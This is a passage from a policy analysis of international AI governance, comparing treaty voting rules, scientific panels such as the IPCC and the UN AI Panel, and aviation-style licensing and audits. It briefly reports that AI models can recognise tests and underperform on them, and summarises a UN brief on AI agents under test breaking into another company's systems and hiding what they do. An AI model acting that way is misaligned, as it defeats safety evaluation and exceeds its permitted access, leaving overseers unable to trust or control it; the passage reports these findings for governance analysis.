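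A treaty could use different voting rules for different decisions. Leading states might get a veto over changes to the thresholds but no vote on whether they had broken them. The Chicago Convention similarly bars a member of the ICAO Council from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. Barring a leading state from the vote would not force it to accept a penalty, but it would let the council record that the state had broken the rules. A simple majority could set the joint laboratory's priorities, because a government that lost such a vote would not have to give anything up.

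### The 2025 draft: consensus between two powers

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would give the leading states broad veto powers. The Executive Council, which would begin with the United States and China, could take what the draft calls "proactive" decisions only by consensus, so either could block one. Each could also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body.

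The draft makes one exception for speed. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of computer cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The notes to the draft imply that either member could also veto it sooner, even if the other considered it essential.

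Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement is viable without both countries. Their proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would apply from the start, so deadlock would leave a strict limit in place, which is an advantage over a treaty in which states still had to agree on the first threshold.

But the limit would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years of deadlock, developers could stay within the limit and train models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend. If the restrictions worked badly, a government that wanted more powerful AI could get it by prolonging the deadlock.

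The two powers would also have a veto over individual projects. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, anywhere in the world, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could hold up a competitor's model on the pretext of safety. The technical body could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but both powers could veto the exemption.

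The Executive Council only slightly resembles the IAEA Board, which oversees nuclear safeguards and which the notes describe as the council's model. The Board has 35 members, decides most questions by majority and gives no member a veto. Under the draft's consensus rule, every new member of the council would add another veto, so making the council more representative would also make agreement harder. With majority voting, the council could add members without adding vetoes.

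The draft's answer is convincing only if both powers already want to stop the race. Each could then watch the other closely, and neither would need a court or a majority of small states to make the other comply. If only one wanted strict limits, it could not get them under the consensus rule. Scher and colleagues accept that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Objections from smaller states

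Countries without a seat on the Executive Council would have to obey it but would have no vote. The council could choose some of them to join its discussions and receive sensitive information. Only council members would pay assessed contributions to the regular budget, which would spare poorer countries the cost but deprive them of the influence that comes with paying.

Smaller states made similar complaints about the IAEA before it existed. In 1956 an Indian delegate warned that control by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Mayhew describes African states' later attempts to get a fair share of the elected seats. Some governments believed they had an informal understanding that Africa and the Middle East would receive two, but in 1957 the General Conference elected only Egypt from the region. In 1961 it approved an amendment to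 give the region more seats, but again elected no African country at the same session.

The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote. A few of its members called this "second-class membership", a criticism that could also apply to the Executive Council's treatment of its guests. The amendment took effect in 1963 and guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three elected seats. The smaller states got these seats because members could change the Board's composition without the consent of every powerful state. By contrast, under the 2025 draft, either the United States or China could permanently block any new member.

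Seats are also hard to change once a treaty is in force. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved enlarging the Board from 35 to 43 seats, but the change takes effect only when two-thirds of members have accepted it, and that number rises as more countries join. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted. At two acceptances a year, roughly the recent pace, the remaining 52 would take 26 years. ICAO's Assembly voted in 2016 to enlarge its Council to 40 seats, but in 2025 it still elected 36 members.

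The 1999 amendment also requires members to approve a list that places every state in a regional group. They have not agreed on one, partly because Arab states objected to including Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia. A state without a group cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan tried for about 30 years to join a group and succeeded only after the 2025 General Conference. Twelve other states still have no group. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by assigning every member to a group when it joins.

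Taiwan would be a harder problem. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would not accept it as a member of the council. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach used for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan allows under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. That would bring Taiwan's factories under the rules without giving it a vote on those rules.

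Governments that prefer a small council have a reasonable argument. When IAEA members discussed a Board of 44 in the 1980s, the United States warned that consensus would be harder to reach and that an executive body might turn into a legislature. Italy, Spain and three other countries replied that a larger Board would be more transparent and would give more states a sense of responsibility. The American argument is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power because speed matters more. But a treaty can balance leading states against the rest without a small council. Under the ozone treaty, all parties vote and the group majorities protect both sides. An AI treaty could let all parties vote on the main thresholds once a year and leave urgent decisions to a smaller council.

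Council seats should also change as the leading countries in AI change. A treaty that names the leading states, as the 2025 draft does, would give them an advantage long after another country had overtaken them. ICAO's regular elections by category handle this better, and they would work for the ten states in the example with major roles in chips or computing, whose ranking could change within a few years.

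### Deliberative assemblies

More seats for governments would not necessarily give ordinary people more influence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a small group of people in rich countries now makes choices about AI that affect everyone. They propose that the council hold deliberative assemblies, but do not explain how these would work.

A citizens' assembly is usually a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to reflect the wider population, who hear from experts, discuss a question over several meetings and make recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens, who in 2017 recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. In 2021 a Global Assembly of about 100 people from around the world met, mostly online, to discuss climate change. It presented its conclusions at that year's UN climate conference, where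 governments had no duty to respond.

An assembly would suit the question of how much risk to accept. Members could hear the commission's estimate of the chance of a disaster and the possible medical benefits, then say what trade-off they considered fair. An assembly would be less useful for judging an individual model, because much of the evidence might be secret and the decision might be urgent. The council could hold an assembly before it set or revised the boundaries between tiers.

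An assembly of one hundred people cannot strictly represent eight billion, and whoever chose the experts and wrote the question could influence the answer. Leading states could also ignore the result. The assembly would have more effect if the treaty required the council to reply in public and give reasons for any recommendation it rejected. Even then, the assembly could embarrass a government with a veto but not overrule it.

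## The scientific commission and the IPCC

A council can set limits on risk only if its members accept an estimate of that risk. In the CIGI design, the commission provides the estimate. People who propose a scientific body for AI usually cite the IPCC as a model, and it has a long record of getting governments to agree on scientific findings. But the IPCC reviews research that is already public, whereas the commission would have to keep rating AI systems that companies may not have released.

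### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is an organisation of governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports by reviewing existing climate research, and the IPCC does no research of its own.

Work on a report starts with an outline. Experts draft it at a scoping meeting, and governments amend and approve it in a plenary session. Governments therefore choose the questions, chapter by chapter, before the authors start.

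Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors from these nominees. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors.

Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 report received more than 78,000 comments.

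Authors state how sure they are in calibrated terms, which have fixed meanings. They rate confidence in five steps from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can give a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "extremely likely" at least 95 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. Readers can use these terms to follow a finding over time. The IPCC judged it likely in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013.

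In the last step, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates must reach consensus on each sentence with the authors in the room, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the report's chapters. In 2021 the approval session took two weeks. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating their wording.

A full IPCC cycle produces a report from each of three working groups, some special reports and a synthesis report. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says a cycle takes six to seven years. The sixth took slightly longer, from the election of its Bureau in October 2015 to the synthesis report in March 2023.

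### What government approval achieves

The record only partly supports the common view that line-by-line approval makes governments accept a report's findings but makes the report slower to produce and less sharp.

Governments' responses to the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming are evidence both for and against the claim about acceptance. In October 2018 governments approved the report's summary, which found that keeping to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked the conference from "welcoming" the report. Yet in 2021 nearly 200 governments wrote the 45 percent figure into the Glasgow Climate Pact. Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding later, but it does not bind the next government. In January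 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

The best-known case of a summary becoming less specific is from 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve one on cutting emissions. They removed figures that showed emissions by countries' income group, because some governments feared the figures would count against them in treaty negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had cut almost three quarters of the text on that subject. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. These are extreme examples, though. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final summaries in 2016 and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. Governments may do the most damage where a finding bears directly on who should pay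 or act, and nearly all of an AI commission's findings would be of that kind.

Line-by-line approval takes less time than critics suggest. Governments approved the outline of the IPCC's 2021 physical science report in September 2017 and its summary in August 2021. The approval session took two weeks of those four years, and writing and review took most of the rest. Governments also cause delay in other ways. At four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025, they failed to agree on when the next set of reports should be ready. An AI panel that dropped line-by-line approval but kept the IPCC's rounds of drafting would still be very slow.

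### The faster ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a quicker system. Its parties must review the controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. One panel covers the science of the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The experts decide their own conclusions. Governments can ask the panels questions and are free to ignore the answers, but they do not approve the text.

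The technology panel also reports every year and handles individual cases. For example, after industrial countries phased out the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, a government could ask for an exemption for farmers who had no good substitute. The panel's specialists examined each request and recommended an amount, and the parties decided. This work is closer to what CIGI's commission would do than anything in an IPCC report.

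The panels can also respond to surprises. In May 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. That November the parties asked for an investigation, and the technology panel delivered its final report on the possible causes in September 2019. By then another group of researchers had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

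Governments acted on the ozone panels' assessments without first approving any of the text, which suggests that approval is not the only way to win acceptance. But the ozone panels had an easier task. They dealt with a short list of chemicals, and many of the technology panel's experts came from companies that made or used those chemicals. Scientists could also measure CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission, but nobody can detect a dangerous AI model that way while it is still inside a company.

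### The International AI Safety Report

AI already has two international scientific assessments, and governments don't approve the text of either. The older one came out of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel of members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The first full report followed in January 2025.

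The second report appeared on 3 February 2026, with input from more than 100 specialists. The law firm Trowers describes it as editorially independent and focused on "emerging risks" from the most advanced general-purpose systems, without specific policy recommendations. Bengio and his co-authors reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. They also reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

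Government nominees can advise Bengio, but the writers decide what goes in the report. The text is more independent than the organisation behind it. The UK started the project, and AISI has supported the writing. If the British government lost interest, the report could be left without staff, and no treaty or UN resolution obliges any other government to take over.

### The UN Scientific Panel

Governments gave the newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a firmer basis by creating it through a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote that August. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and it can add thematic briefs. It presents the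 report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's annual meeting on the subject.

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The United Nations (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Two of the members are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

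Governments can comment when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, as on 19 June 2026, but they have no power over the text. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Members met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

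Much of the report concerns how fast AI is advancing and how poorly outsiders can measure it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The Panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. That is roughly a three- to eightfold increase each year, so even an annual report would soon be out of date. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel concludes that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

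The Panel also documents how few countries have any say in AI. In 2025, 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Private companies produced 91 percent of that year's notable models. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. AI works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

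The members decline to draw a conclusion on several subjects. On employment, they cite an American study that found a relative fall of about 15 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on jobs or wages. They also regard the actual risk that AI will help someone start a pandemic as poorly understood. They count more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence of how well these work.

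This candour is useful, but the Panel's language is looser than the IPCC's. In the executive summary, members warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they attach no probability or level of confidence to the warning. A government cannot tell whether the members meant a one percent or a fifty percent chance, or whether they agreed with one another.

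The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The brief examines how agents being tested at OpenAI that summer broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It concluded that greater capability can help a system with the wrong goals find loopholes and hide what it is doing, and that stopping this incident does not show that people could control more capable agents. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It reviewed possible safeguards from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but did not recommend any.

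The brief came out about two months after the events, far faster than anything the IPCC could produce. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a company's poor security and oversight as a mysterious fault in the model, and that making companies liable would be a better remedy than technical research on controlling agents. They are too hard on the Panel in one respect, because it called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. But their criticism shows that even a panel that recommends nothing makes contestable choices about which incident to study and what to call the cause.

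The Panel held its second in-person meeting in Barbados in November 2026. Guterres went there to co-host a summit on AI safety. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The Oxford proposal: experts and a council of states

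In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written before governments settled the Panel's design, the Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving states a larger part in it. They wanted to keep the political backing that the IPCC gets from its members without letting any one government hold up a report.

The plan includes an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to companies or governments. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and development goals. Up to three members of each group could come from industry, because companies know most about the newest systems. Each group would report every six months, and the committee would combine the results into an annual report.

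The General Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 states for three years to oversee the experts. The council would approve the list of experts and the annual report. The experts' wording would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it. A government that disagreed with a sentence could add a footnote of dissent.

With 40 states, an amendment would need 27 votes. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, one government can hold out until the others soften a sentence, but under the proposed rule it could only add a footnote showing readers who objected and to what. Morse and colleagues accept that this departs from the practice of other scientific panels, and justify it by the need to report every year.

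The council would also have to approve the full report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block it and use that threat to bargain over the text. The damage would be limited, because the working groups could publish their own reports as preliminary drafts without the council's approval. Under the IPCC's rules, by contrast, a dispute over the summary can delay the whole report.

Governments created one panel of 40 experts and no council of states. This design protects the report's text better than the Oxford plan would, but governments have little reason to defend a report they had no part in. The table compares the main designs.

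| Body | Who writes | Who approves the text | How often | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists, mostly government nominees | Governments, by consensus, line by line for the summary | Every six to seven years, with special reports between | Published research |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Experts, including some from industry | The experts | At least every four years; technology panel also yearly | Published research, measurements and industry data |
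| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under a chair | The chair and writers | About once a year | Existing research |
| UN Panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | The experts | Yearly, with briefs between | Existing research |
| Morse and colleagues' plan | Expert committee and four working groups | 40 states, by two thirds if consensus fails | Yearly, with half-yearly group reports | Existing research |
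| Commission in the CIGI design | Scientists | The commission; the council sets the tiers | Continuously | Capability tests, and proxies such as compute |

### From reviewing research to rating systems

The last row needs a different kind of evidence from the others. IPCC authors work from papers that any scientist can read. Much of the underlying data is public too, and dozens of institutes run their own climate models and compare the results. Outsiders can therefore show when the authors have misjudged a finding.

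CIGI's commission would assess how dangerous a type of AI system is now and revise its assessment whenever the evidence changed. It could not wait for published research, because by the time academics had studied a new model, the company that made it might have sold it to millions of people and trained its successor. The commission's scientists would need to test models before release, with and without their safeguards. They would also need to know about models that companies use internally and never sell.

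The commission would have to rate systems in the upper tiers before anyone built them, so its scientists would also need companies' plans for future models. Companies guard these plans at least as closely as their finished models.

The UN Panel has no such powers and cannot make a company hand over anything. Its founding resolution limits it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and to non-military matters. The *Preliminary Report* therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious uses of chemistry and biology. The proposed safety protocol covers weapons, so the Panel could not serve as the protocol's commission without a new mandate.

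Access would not solve every problem. The *Preliminary Report* notes that some models can recognise a test and may perform worse on it than they could, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. The Panel also concludes that testers should examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users. This complicates the commission's task of rating types of model, because the same model may be harmless as a chatbot and dangerous once it can run code on a company's network. The commission would probably have to rate combinations, such as a given level of hacking skill with and without internet access.

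Continuous rating is less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the commission raised the rating of a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company could restrict it the same day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. For open-weight models, the rating before release therefore matters most, and the commission should leave a wider margin for what users may later add or remove.

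The tiers also require a judgment about probability that both existing assessments avoid. Tucker and colleagues quote the Panel's statement that "no reliable estimate" exists of how likely outcomes such as human extinction are. That position is reasonable for a report but of little help to a council that must place a system in a tier. The IPCC's method would help, because the commission could give a range, state its confidence in it and record which members disagreed. But with evidence this thin, the range would often be so wide that the tier would depend on the CIGI design's cautious rule rather than on the evidence.

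### Secrecy, overlap and appointments

Companies will object that access to unpublished models exposes trade secrets, and that weights or attack methods could leak from an international body. The second worry is more serious, because stolen weights could be used to cause the harm that the commission is meant to prevent. The commission's scientists could avoid holding the weights by working on the company's premises or asking a national institute to run the tests. Companies already allow some of this. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

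JECFA, the expert committee on food additives, also provides a precedent for assessments that rely on secret data. It has long used unpublished studies from manufacturers and published only its own evaluation of them. The drawbacks are that outsiders have to trust the committee and that the manufacturer ran the study. In AI, the United States and China would each suspect the other's testers, so two teams from different countries could repeat the most important tests and publish whether their results agreed. A voluntary scheme would still fail whenever a company had something to hide, so the commission would need a legal right of access, which only governments can give it.

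Another objection is that AI already has too many reports. The two existing ones overlap a good deal. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including its dependence on developers' goodwill. The better defence of having both is that they have different readers and subjects. The Safety Report goes deeply into the risks of advanced systems, while the UN Panel also covers jobs, languages, schools and children's rights, which matter more to many governments. The more usual defence is that two assessments can check each other, though these two would do that better if they had different leaders and sources. Morse and colleagues suggested making AISI vice-chair of the UN working group on risk, so that the two reports could merge if governments wished. A rating commission would duplicate neither, since neither rates systems,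 but it would compete with both for the same experts.

Appointments are the hardest of these problems to solve. Oweke points out that four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Publishing the list lets critics raise the issue, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A commission that could take a model off the market should get its money from compulsory state contributions, not from donors with a stake in AI companies.

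Governments also try to influence appointments, including at the IPCC. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House whether the IPCC's chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, could be replaced. He lost his post in a vote of member governments in 2002, after the United States withdrew its support. The UN Panel's limit of two members per nationality prevents any country from packing it, and members promise not to take instructions from governments. But Oweke notes that the founding resolution does not set out how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments decide those rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

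The Oxford plan's ban on current industry and government ties would be appropriate for the people who sign the commission's ratings. But it would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they work for AI companies. The ozone treaty's technology panel accepted industry experts' conflicts of interest in return for their knowledge. This worked partly because many of their companies could profit from selling substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI company has no substitute to sell if the commission rates its best model as too dangerous. Its staff could give evidence and answer questions, but they should not vote on the rating.

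## How the agency would set standards and license developers

In the CIGI design, once the commission had rated a type of model and the council had set the limits, the agency would write detailed rules for developers. National regulators would do most of the checking that developers followed them. Civil aviation has long divided the work in much the same way, so its record is a good guide to how an AI agency might perform.

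### Standards, certificates, licences and accreditation

A technical standard is a written specification, such as a list of the tests a model must pass before release. It is binding only if a law or contract requires people to follow it. A certificate is a checker's statement that a particular product, person or organisation meets a standard. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Accreditation is one body's approval of another as competent to issue certificates or licences.

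Forestry has a well-known system that certifies companies without licensing them. As *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes, the Forest Stewardship Council writes standards for sustainable logging. More than 40 organisations check companies against these standards, and a separate body accredits the checkers. A company without a certificate can still sell its wood, though often for less. A developer of a tier-two AI model, however, could not legally work without a licence.

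| Term | Example from aviation | Equivalent in the CIGI design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ICAO's minimum requirements for pilots | The agency's rules on safety tests and cybersecurity |
| Certificate | A national authority's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy | An outside evaluator's statement that a model meets the standard |
| Licence | A pilot's licence from a national authority | A national regulator's permission to develop a tier-two model |
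| Accreditation | No exact equivalent, but ICAO audits national authorities | The agency's approval of a national regulator |

### From the agency down to the developer

Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a tier-two model in a Norwegian data centre, and the agency had accredited both countries' regulators. Brazil's regulator would check the company's plans against the common standards and license it. Norway's regulator would already have licensed the data centre, probably on condition that it refused unlicensed developers. The agency would check that both regulators were doing their jobs, but would not normally examine the model itself.

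Cass-Beggs and colleagues say little about what a licence would require. Trager and colleagues are more specific and suggest three kinds:

- A licence for each model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell its regulator about the data, the training method and the hardware.
- A licence for each company that trains such models. The company would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
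- A licence for each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would account for its chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report any customer training a frontier model.

The reports from data centres would help close a loophole. A developer could split one large training run among several data centres so that each part stayed below the threshold, but a regulator with reports from all of them could add the parts together.

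The CIGI rule for tier two requires a licence from everyone who develops or uses such a system. If the leading chatbots fell into tier two, hundreds of millions of people would need licences. The agency could avoid this problem with a general licence that automatically covered anyone using a model through a licensed company's service. Only people who held the model's weights or used it without its safeguards would then need individual licences.

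In a country with no accredited regulator, the agency would license and audit companies itself. Trager and colleagues propose a similar service for states that ask for it, though the state would keep the power to punish companies. Having the agency do this work would save small countries the cost of hiring specialists, and other governments might trust the results more. However, the agency also monitors whether states comply, so in these countries it would be checking its own work.

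Regional regulators could avoid this conflict, since the CIGI design lets the agency accredit bodies other than national ones. In aviation, six small island states in the eastern Caribbean already share one safety authority.

### How ICAO adopts a standard

ICAO has more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures. It says a new one usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. ULC, Poland's aviation authority, describes the main steps. A proposal goes to the Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts nominated by governments. The commission reviews it, asks states and international organisations for comments, and reviews it again. The ICAO Council can then adopt it by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of its 36 members. Under the Chicago Convention, a majority of member states, currently 97, can still cancel the standard by registering their disapproval before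 it takes effect.

A state that cannot or will not meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within 60 days if the standard has been amended. ICAO then informs every other state. States promise only to try to follow recommended practices.

A government that uses this opt-out to apply lower standards may find that other countries refuse its aircraft, because states are required to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

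Many governments have neglected to report their differences from ICAO standards. An ICAO manual listed on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, found that more than 70 percent of states had no effective system for doing so. ICAO's 2013 paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* attributed this to a lack of trained staff and the large number of amendments. ICAO itself took an average of 22 months, and in one case 45, to publish the differences that states had reported. In 2018, ICAO reported fewer than 50 replies to its letters about amendments to the rules on border formalities at airports, and it still did not know whether many states followed most of those rules.

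An AI agency should not copy the opt-out for its most important standards. An airline with badly trained pilots mainly endangers its own passengers, and other countries can keep its planes out. Thieves who stole a model's weights from a badly guarded data centre could use them against anyone. The proposed safety protocol would require every party to enforce the common standards, though it could let governments choose their own methods as long as they achieved the same level of safety.

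### What ICAO's audits have found

ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors look at a country's laws, inspectors and technical expertise, and at whether the authority finds safety problems and gets them fixed. ICAO publishes each country's score in its *Safety Audit Results*.

In July 2026 ICAO reported that the world average had risen to 69 percent. The main weaknesses were in fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. All three are part of the daily work of regulation, which is harder than passing a law. AI regulators would probably have worse versions of the same problems, because they would compete with AI companies for the few people who can test frontier models.

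Full audits are also rare. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) records 15 safety audits and six smaller validation missions that year. At 15 a year, ICAO would need almost 13 years to audit all 193 members once, although it also collects information between visits. That pace would be too slow for AI, but only a few countries have frontier developers, so the agency could audit those countries' regulators every year and visit other countries less often.

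When auditors find an urgent danger, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern", as it did once in 2025. ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, but other governments can keep them out. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs its own assessments against ICAO's standards and can bar airlines from countries that fail. ICAO also helps countries improve. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and the country resolved the concern.

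The audits' effect on flight safety is hard to determine. Trager and colleagues point out that airliners had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly in those 75 years, and ICAO only began its audits late in that period.

Fatal accidents fell to 4 in 2025, from 10 the year before, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. The CIGI design mainly addresses rare, large disasters. Good audit scores and a decline in small AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the agency was preventing large ones.

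### Certifying states and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues want to enforce AI standards mainly through the threat of exclusion, which works informally in aviation. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify states, leaving companies and models to national regulators. To be certified, a state would have to put the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of any product that contains AI from an uncertified state or depends on such AI anywhere in its supply chain. They could also stop selling AI chips to uncertified states.

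The scheme could make these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish a state that breaks an agreement because each hopes others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate.

A state might join to protect its AI exports. Suppose its companies make $1 billion a year in profit from those exports, and lax rules save them $300 million a year. If participating states buy 20 percent of the exports, staying out costs about $200 million, less than the savings. If they buy 60 percent, it costs $600 million, and joining is cheaper. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. The process also works in reverse, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, others could follow.

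A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most types of treaty had failed to achieve their aims. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve the others. This supports attaching penalties to an AI treaty, but it doesn't show that trade bans would work for software.

Certifying states would also appeal to governments with leading AI companies, because their own regulators would examine those companies and foreign officials would see fewer secrets. Setting standards could still reveal some. Suppose an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The compute threshold should then fall by a factor of ten, but a sudden American request to lower it would reveal the discovery to rivals. The United States could ask for the change without explaining why, but other governments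 would then have little reason to agree.

The scheme would be much harder to enforce than a ban on unsafe airlines. Officials can see which country an aircraft comes from, but they may be unable to tell which AI helped design a drug or a piece of software. A company could also download an open-weight model from an uncertified state without going through customs.

Trade bans would be weakest against the states that matter most. If the United States stayed out, other countries would have to give up American AI products, including many of the best models, and might lose access to American chips. Most would probably find a reason to certify the United States anyway. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues excluded these uses because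 they expect military agreements to take longer.

### The evidence from the FATF's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, already judges whole countries in this way. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted 40 recommendations and, separately, whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The FATF then publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix the problems under closer monitoring. The "black list" has long included Iran and North Korea, and the FATF calls for extra checks on transactions with the countries on it and sometimes for stronger measures.

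There is fairly good evidence that the lists make governments change their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF requires. She argues that banks did much of the enforcement by treating listed countries as riskier. Pakistan, which went on the grey list in 2018, completed 34 required actions before the FATF removed it in 2022.

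Being listed can also be expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. Some of that drop may reflect other troubles in the same countries, but even a much smaller loss would worry a finance minister.

It is much less clear whether the lists reduce money laundering. The FATF reported that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but it also said that many still struggled to take effective action. Nobody can measure laundering well enough to know whether it has fallen. ICAO's auditors found a similar gap between rules and practice.

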